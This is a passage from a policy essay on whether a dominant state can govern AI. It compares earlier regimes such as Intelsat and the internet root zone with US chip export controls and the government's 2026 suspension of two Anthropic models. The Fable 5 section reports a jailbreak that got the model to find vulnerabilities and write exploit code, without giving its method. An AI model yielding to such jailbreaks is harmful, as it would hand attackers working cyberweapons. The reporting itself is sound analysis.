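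CoCom's members closed it in March 1994 because they had lost their common enemy, even though the United States was more dominant than at any time since the 1940s. This counts against a theory that ties a regime's survival to its leader's strength. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, includes Russia. Its members still agree on control lists by consensus, but they can no longer veto one another's sales.

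### Intelsat

In the early 1960s, the United States could have built a world communications satellite system by itself, but it committed to sharing one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which favours copying the arrangement for AI, attributes the decision to the Cold War. The US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected that AT&T, the telephone company, would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962, Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with foreign partners. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated the best terms they could.

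The interim agreements of 1964 gave votes in proportion to expected use, which made Comsat by far the largest voter. They were signed quickly, on terms that favoured the United States, in return for a promise to renegotiate. The later terms are in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), the text of the treaty that took effect in 1973.

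| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | 40% at most, whatever its use |
| Votes needed for important decisions | The American share plus 12.5 percentage points (8.5 for some decisions after 60 days) | At least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Could the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No |
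| Could it pass a decision alone? | No | No |

The 1964 figures come from Forethought and are slightly inconsistent. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, which would have cut the United States' share from 60.1% to 49.9%. Histories usually give its starting share as 61%, which would have fallen to 50.6%. Either way, the negotiators had arranged for the United States to keep its veto however many countries joined.

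They set the other threshold just as carefully. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes to reach 12.5%. After 60 days of deadlock over a budget, contract or launch, the lower threshold applied, and the United States needed only those three countries' votes. Europe could therefore delay such decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The voting record is little help in telling who gave way, because a country that expects to lose a vote may agree beforehand.

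The 1973 rules ended the American veto, though the 40% cap alone would not have done so. If the American governor on a board of 20 opposed a proposal, the other 19 would have 60% of the votes, short of the two thirds needed to pass it. But a proposal could also pass with the support of 17 governors, however few votes they had, so the United States would need three other governors on its side to block it. Intelsat's own staff had also taken over management of the system from Comsat by 1979.

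The United States kept some power outside the voting rules, because for years only it was willing and able to launch other Western countries' large satellites. When France and West Germany wanted a launch for their communications satellite, Symphonie, they had to promise not to use it commercially. This veto over what other countries could do protected Intelsat from a competitor, but it also helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Within Intelsat, the members' assembly could not stop a separate satellite system, because the 1971 treaty let it give only a recommendation.

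Intelsat worked well by its own standards. It launched its first satellite in 1965, reached every continent in 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. It lasted 28 years after the United States lost its veto, until its members privatised it in 2001. By then, regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables were competing for its customers in rich countries, and its rule against price discrimination meant it could not cut prices there without cutting them everywhere. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the American motive for supporting it. Like CoCom, the regime ended while the United States was very strong.

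### The internet's root zone

The root zone is the master list of web address endings, such as .com and .fr, and of who keeps the records for each. A computer may need this information when someone types a web address. If two versions of the list were in wide use, the same address could lead to different places, so nearly everyone relies on one.

From the late 1990s, ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, checked each requested change to the internet's list of top-level domains. The US Department of Commerce then approved it, and an American company, now called Verisign, published it. This gave the United States a veto over every change. It generally treated approval as a check that ICANN had followed its own procedures, but it could apply pressure earlier in the process. In 2005 the department asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx ending for pornography after thousands of people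 complained. ICANN later rejected the proposal, then approved it in 2011.

The US government had said in 1998 that it meant to hand over its role, but it had not done so, and other governments complained that one country should not supervise a worldwide resource. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance strengthened their case, and the leaders of the main internet technical organisations called for faster change. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its approval role on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Some members of Congress warned that authoritarian states would gain control, and four American states sued to stop the transfer. A judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

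ICANN moved the work to an affiliate, and representatives of companies, technical groups, users and governments gained the power to reject ICANN's budgets and remove its directors. No government has a veto over changes to the root zone. The root zone kept working, and the operators of the servers that carry it kept using the same file. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove the .ru ending, and ICANN refused, saying its role was neutral.

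ICANN is the clearest of the five cases of a regime that outlived its leader's control, but it is limited as evidence. It is still subject to American law, so the United States kept some influence after giving up a specific power. The root zone is also unusually easy to keep going, because a country that leaves this shared list mostly harms its own users. A shared format for reporting AI accidents might last for the same reason, but a limit on training AI models would not, since a developer that secretly broke it could gain a lead.

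### Comparing the cases

| Case | Dominant state | Veto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States | Permanent members of the Security Council, over punishment; the plan would have removed it | Never formed |
| Non-proliferation | Two rivals, later mainly the United States | Permanent members, over punishment; more than 30 states, over amendments | In force since 1970 |
| CoCom | United States, among its allies | Every member, over the lists and exceptional sales | Ended in 1994 without a common enemy |
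| Intelsat | United States | United States alone until 1973, then only with three other governors | Privatised in 2001 under competition |
| Internet root zone | United States | United States, over each change until 2016; no government since | Still working without American approval |

American dominance helped CoCom, Intelsat and the root zone begin. It was not enough to establish international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, when the Soviet Union, the state that mattered most, did not need American help and was building its own bomb. Two rivals could begin a regime when both wanted to restrain third countries, which is easier than restraining each other. Intelsat and the root zone survived the loss of the American veto, so regimes did not always need a leading state with a veto to last.

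Counting the successes in the table would be misleading because the cases are famous and the United States led or jointly led in all of them, so we cannot use them to separate the effects of dominance from those of American policy. A different selection could include the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which middle-sized states and campaigners created without the United States, Russia or China. That case would support the idea that regimes can form without a hegemon, but it would also show that they may lack important members, since those three countries had some of the largest stocks of mines and did not join.

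AI differs from all five technologies in who owns it. Governments owned the bombs and the bomb factories in 1946, and the US government created the company that ran Intelsat. Private companies build most frontier models, so a leading state would first have to make its own companies obey any limit it offered to rivals. Models are also far easier to steal than bomb material, and the theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. Chips are more like nuclear materials, and in one respect they are easier to control, because fewer companies dominate their supply chain. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of equipment covered by the main nuclear export-control group, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

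Speed is the other large difference. The commission that discussed the Baruch Plan took almost two years to report that it was deadlocked, and Intelsat's members needed four years to negotiate their permanent agreement and bring it into force. Frontier models can change a lot in that time. Intelsat's founders avoided the delay by starting with interim terms and a fixed duty to renegotiate them, which let them launch a satellite within a year of signing. An AI agreement could use the same method, but the leading state would have to accept from the start that it might later lose its voting advantage.

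## Who controls AI chips in practice

The United States has a larger share of the world's AI compute today than it had of rich countries' output in the 1950s, when it dominated the world economy. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes for itself), and the rest in other countries. If dominance over a resource is enough to govern it, this should be easiest to see in the chip trade.

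### Location, ownership and supply

A data centre in Malaysia may belong to a company in Singapore and rent its computing power to a developer in Beijing. The government best placed to stop the data centre's next delivery of chips is in a fourth country, the United States.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Where new compute has gone since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
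| Ownership | 71% (five companies, end of 2025) | About 11% (measured by electric power) |

The location figures come from Epoch AI, as does the count of chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose combined share was 63% in early 2024. The 11% for China is from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Measuring by power probably overstates China's share of computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

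Other gaps in the data hide Chinese compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips. Even if China owned twice as much compute as the table shows, the five American companies would still own about three times as much as China. Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share will reach only about 15% by 2031.

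The future supply of AI chips is less under American control. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. But TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip that these companies design.

### How the American veto works

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states turn positions in a network into power. Networks of trade and communication tend to grow around a few hubs. A government that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub or cut others off from it. They call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, which disconnected Iranian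 banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is the main institution controlling AI chips. It requires a licence to sell chips above a set performance level to certain destinations or customers. Officials review each seller's application under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that they will normally refuse, while "case-by-case" review means that they may approve if the seller meets the conditions. The location of the buyer's parent company also matters. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from May confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese-owned companies outside China.

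Many AI chips go from TSMC's factories to foreign customers without entering the United States. The United States controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American licensing to certain goods made abroad. The goods must be the direct product of American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories all depend on American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. In 2020 the United States used it against Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

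American control over AI chips now continues after delivery. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American parts bring foreign-made equipment under the rule however small their share of its value, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

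These rules also produce the panopticon effect. Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres who their customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. A government that began by controlling hardware shipments is therefore learning who uses the hardware and for what.

### Chokepoints outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a legal claim over foreign factories, but Washington cannot easily punish the ones it needs. If TSMC ignored an American refusal, the United States could cut off its software and spare parts, but this would also stop production of Nvidia's chips. Punishment also hurts the punisher in Eichengreen's model of exchange rates. TSMC has so far had good reasons to comply, since its largest customers are American, so the threat has not been tested.

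The Netherlands has the most complete veto of any ally, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China. After negotiations with Washington, it began to require licences for some older machines in 2023, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. But ASML still made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024, largely with older machines that remained legal. The United States also has leverage, because ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for the company's most advanced machines. But Washington exempted the Netherlands and Japan when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

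South Korea has influence over AI chips because they need very fast memory next to the processor, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) names two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, among the suppliers. The other large maker, Micron, is American, so cutting off the supply completely would require both countries to refuse sales. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

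Allies have also used their chokepoints for their own purposes. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. In September 2025, after South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to the country but suspended them within days.

By contrast, allies have followed the American lead against China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, attributes China's difficulty in producing AI chips at scale to the combination of American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States proposed those controls and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to join, and there is little sign that either would have begun them alone. The five governments could in principle be a k-group without a leader, but here one state organised the others. The chip case therefore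 supports the claim that a dominant state helps, but not that one is strictly necessary.

### Two years of reversals

The allies' vetoes limit what the United States can do, but most of the changes since January 2025 began in Washington.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and sales stop |
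| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, and Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15% of the revenue from their chip sales to China |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

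The AI Diffusion Rule would have divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including all four governments with the chokepoints described above, could have bought chips almost freely. Most other countries would have been limited to about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027 unless they or their companies got special approval, and countries under an arms embargo would have got none. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to give access to places willing to accept safety and security measures. This was the closest the United States came to rewarding good behaviour with chips, but the administration dropped the rule days before most companies had to comply.

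Nothing replaced it for eighteen months. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Southeast Asian countries had already become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, apparently because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could rent them there. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American-owned companies. Under the rule, the Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. In the week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports, though Malaysia may have had its own reasons for requiring this.

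The H200 decision went in the opposite direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a seller to show that exports to China will not delay any American customer's order, and an American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they are shipped. Shipments to China can be at most half as large as shipments of the same chip to American customers. If American customers had bought a million, Chinese customers could buy 500,000, or a third of the combined total.

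The decisions also exposed disagreements within the government, which a theory that treats the hegemon as a single actor largely misses. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Months later, BIS announced the November restrictions in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them and directed the agency to issue them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign of a split over whether to act at all.

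The State Department launched a group called Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring suppliers together. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its declaration, a non-binding promise to cooperate on supply chains from minerals to data centres. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting but did not sign. The United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

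Membership in Pax Silica has not protected countries from American controls. Singapore is on the November list, and the United Arab Emirates also faces a new licence requirement, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule requires factories to treat advanced chips as restricted unless the designer has a recognised status, and designers headquartered in Israel cannot use one of the main ways to get that status. Pax Silica gives its members a forum, but they have no vote on American licences.

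### Supplying a public good or selling access

The United States has shown some will to act as a hegemon, if will is measured by the sales a state makes its own companies give up. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. However, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the United States is making Nvidia give up much less than the forecast suggests.

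The terms for the H200 resemble a sale more than a public good. The government collects a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Most of the conditions protect American buyers or keep the chips from prohibited users. None requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to accept limits on training. BIS says its aim is to maintain American "technological superiority", and the controls do not restrict what American companies do with the same chips.

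Defenders of the controls could argue that limiting the Chinese army's computing power makes other countries safer, whatever Washington's motives. That benefit goes mainly to countries that fear Chinese power more than American power, so it is at most a public good within an alliance. The AI Diffusion Rule had a better claim to being a wider public good because it tied access to security standards, though the United States wrote those standards alone.

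### Smuggled and rented chips

In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false accusations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to handle.

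The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the upper end, most of China's compute would be smuggled. The cases also differ in size. One involved a college student and six chips, while in another, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. That case and the allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company, account for almost nine tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions, and a court could still reject either.

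Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with smuggling, though countries sometimes record the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

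Renting is harder to measure. Remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures that Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies do not publish what Chinese customers use, so any such figure is partly a guess.

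It is also uncertain whether BIS can legally stop the renting. The agency had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS then supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but issued the November rule without waiting for Congress. A company that loses its Chinese customers could cite that history in court. A Chinese developer might also be able to rent small amounts of capacity from many data centres, though this would work poorly for training a large model, which needs thousands of closely connected chips.

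China's own production is the smallest of the three leaks for now. Huawei's output is low, and according to Epoch AI, the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

### China's power to refuse

China also controls a chokepoint, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines.

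In October 2025 China went much further, announcing its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell goods abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and China would review uses in advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year. As part of the same truce, the United States suspended a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. That suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

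A rival thus got the United States to set aside one of its export controls. This counts against calling the United States a hegemon over chips by the definition in the first section, at least where China is concerned. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China, but it can't keep China from retaliating.

China can also refuse to buy. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100, so China was holding back nearly as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products in one quarter. An H200 sale therefore needed the consent of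 the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia, and each had withheld it at some point.

### Whether the controls work

The strongest argument for the controls is how far China is behind in AI chips. It has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and cannot yet make enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He would have had little reason to say this if Chinese companies could easily find substitutes.

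The Institute for Progress also argues that each H200 exported to China reduces American compute by more than it increases China's, because older and newer Nvidia chips compete for the same manufacturing capacity and the newer ones deliver more computing power from it. This is true only while factories are full. If TSMC had spare capacity, exporting the H200 would not leave American buyers with less compute, and the argument against it would have to be about what China does with the chip.

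Critics can cite a study that Indian Express describes in *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. It found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If so, the controls failed to stop the companies they were most meant to slow down. But those companies may have rented the chips abroad, in which case the November rule could make a difference. Developers who still train on Nvidia chips are also still subject to American control over supply.

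Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that shutting American companies out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. The Institute for Progress replies that China will create demand for domestic chips whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there. China turned away the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which supports this reply. But earlier American bans may be part of the reason China wants its own supply so badly, and no one can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without those bans.

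The controls have probably made compute scarcer and more expensive in China without keeping it from the best developers. Their effect on the models is less clear, because compute is only one input. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, partly because its data was better chosen.

### How long the control can last

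The United States is not bound to keep its chip controls. In early 2025, a Malaysian company planning a data centre could expect a national limit on chips. By May it could expect no limit, and by the end of 2026 it needed a licence for new chips and another to keep serving large Chinese customers. CoCom's lists also changed, but its members negotiated the changes. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the lack of a permanent legal framework as one of the gaps in the current controls.

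Political accidents can matter as much as strategy. The Associated Press reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) that the November rule came out days after Huang resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. In Krasner's terms, rules that shift this easily with short-term interests are hardly a regime, even if one country has the power to enforce them.

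Some members of Congress want to make reversals harder. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like arms sales. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by passing a joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through the equivalent procedure. In practice, the bill would mainly give Congress advance notice of sales. It would not stop a president from refusing sales that earlier presidents had allowed.

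The concentration of supply should outlast any one policy. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan took about a decade to cut its dependence on China from around 90% to 60%, and advanced lithography is much harder to replace than a refinery. The United States and its allies could hold power over chips for many years. But every policy reversal gives buyers another reason to look for other suppliers, even buyers who have no quarrel with the United States.

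## Who can stop the release of a frontier model in practice

Control over chips influences which models companies can train, but stopping a finished model requires a different power. The United States first used that power in June 2026, against the American company Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

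On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

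### The disputed reason

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and the public accounts of his reasons come mainly from Anthropic and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Both describe a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found to work on Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's version, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and acted only after it refused. Sacks considered the danger grave and compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyberweapon.

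Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, calling the jailbreak narrow and saying the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. According to Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code.

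If those results are right, the order did little to protect against this technique, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but the government has not published evidence against it.

The order is easier to defend if the first jailbreak was an early sign of more serious ones. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the argument that a cautious government stops access first and settles the technical dispute later. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. But it suspected that every other developer's safeguards have the same weakness, and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Officials who accept the cautious argument therefore need a way to decide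 which models are dangerous enough to justify stopping access, and Lutnick did not offer one.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Congress has not passed a law for licensing AI models, so Lutnick used export law. BIS, the agency that runs the chip controls, can write to a single company and immediately require a licence, without consulting the public. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country.

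Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds weaknesses in applying these rules to Fable 5. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but he restricted foreigners from every country. The order better fits another law he cited, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

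The second weakness is that people who use a model may not receive any technology. A company that emails a missile design to a foreign engineer clearly transfers technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers without ever seeing the model's parameters. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, which is consistent with its earlier advice on rented computing power.

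The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from ordinary finished software to its source code, and the rules do not treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker reason for blocking the whole model.

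Export law fits the parameters better, since anyone who has them can run the model. But the parameters never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them alone would have affected only foreign employees, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the problem.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether the order was lawful. This uncertainty made little difference to the order's effect, because Anthropic obeyed it before objecting. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which would have made a long fight with the government especially expensive.

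### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and on 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. He let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier that month. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

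Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to his letter, which Reuters saw (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and "future models".

Anthropic also publicly committed to giving government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

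The promise about future models may matter more than the 18 days of controls. The government gave up a licence requirement that a court might have struck down, and gained a say in future releases without a clear legal right to one. It also kept some influence over the current models. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to other partners, including foreign ones, although the company no longer needed a licence.

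### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing models before release. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directed officials to write secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

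That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the order does not change the existing legal powers of government departments, so it did not stop Lutnick from requiring a licence under export law.

Then, in late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and publicly disclosed the request. According to DW, the company also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

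| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Form | Binding order with penalties | Request |
| Who acted | Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices |
| First organisations allowed access | More than 100, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 |
| General release | 1 July, 19 days after the order | 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch |

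*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the figure of about 20 organisations. The government approved customers one by one, and it was unclear what criteria it used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). CNA reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the government picking the customers".

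When the restrictions ended, a White House official denied that the administration had approved anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This probably describes the executive order correctly. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to switch off two models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as an order.

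### A regime or a series of single decisions

Krasner defines a regime as having principles, norms, rules and decision procedures. The American arrangement has the beginnings of the first two. Officials and the leading developers share the principle that a model with strong hacking abilities is a national security matter, and companies seem to be adopting the norm of showing such a model to the government before releasing it.

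The rules and procedures are much harder to find. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer can therefore expect the government to want to see its next model, but cannot look up what would make officials object.

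In December 2026, companies that had signed a separate White House accord on AI safety agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and promised more oversight of AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues thought it unclear what form this would take, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

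By December companies had changed how they prepare a launch, so the United States had more than a series of unrelated decisions. It did not yet have a domestic regime whose rules would survive a new administration or a dispute with one company. It was even further from an international regime, because other governments had no part in deciding who could use the models.

### What Europe and China can stop

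The European Union's AI Act sets out rules for blocking a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that sell in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model and open a dialogue with the company. If its concerns remain, it can tell the company to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine.

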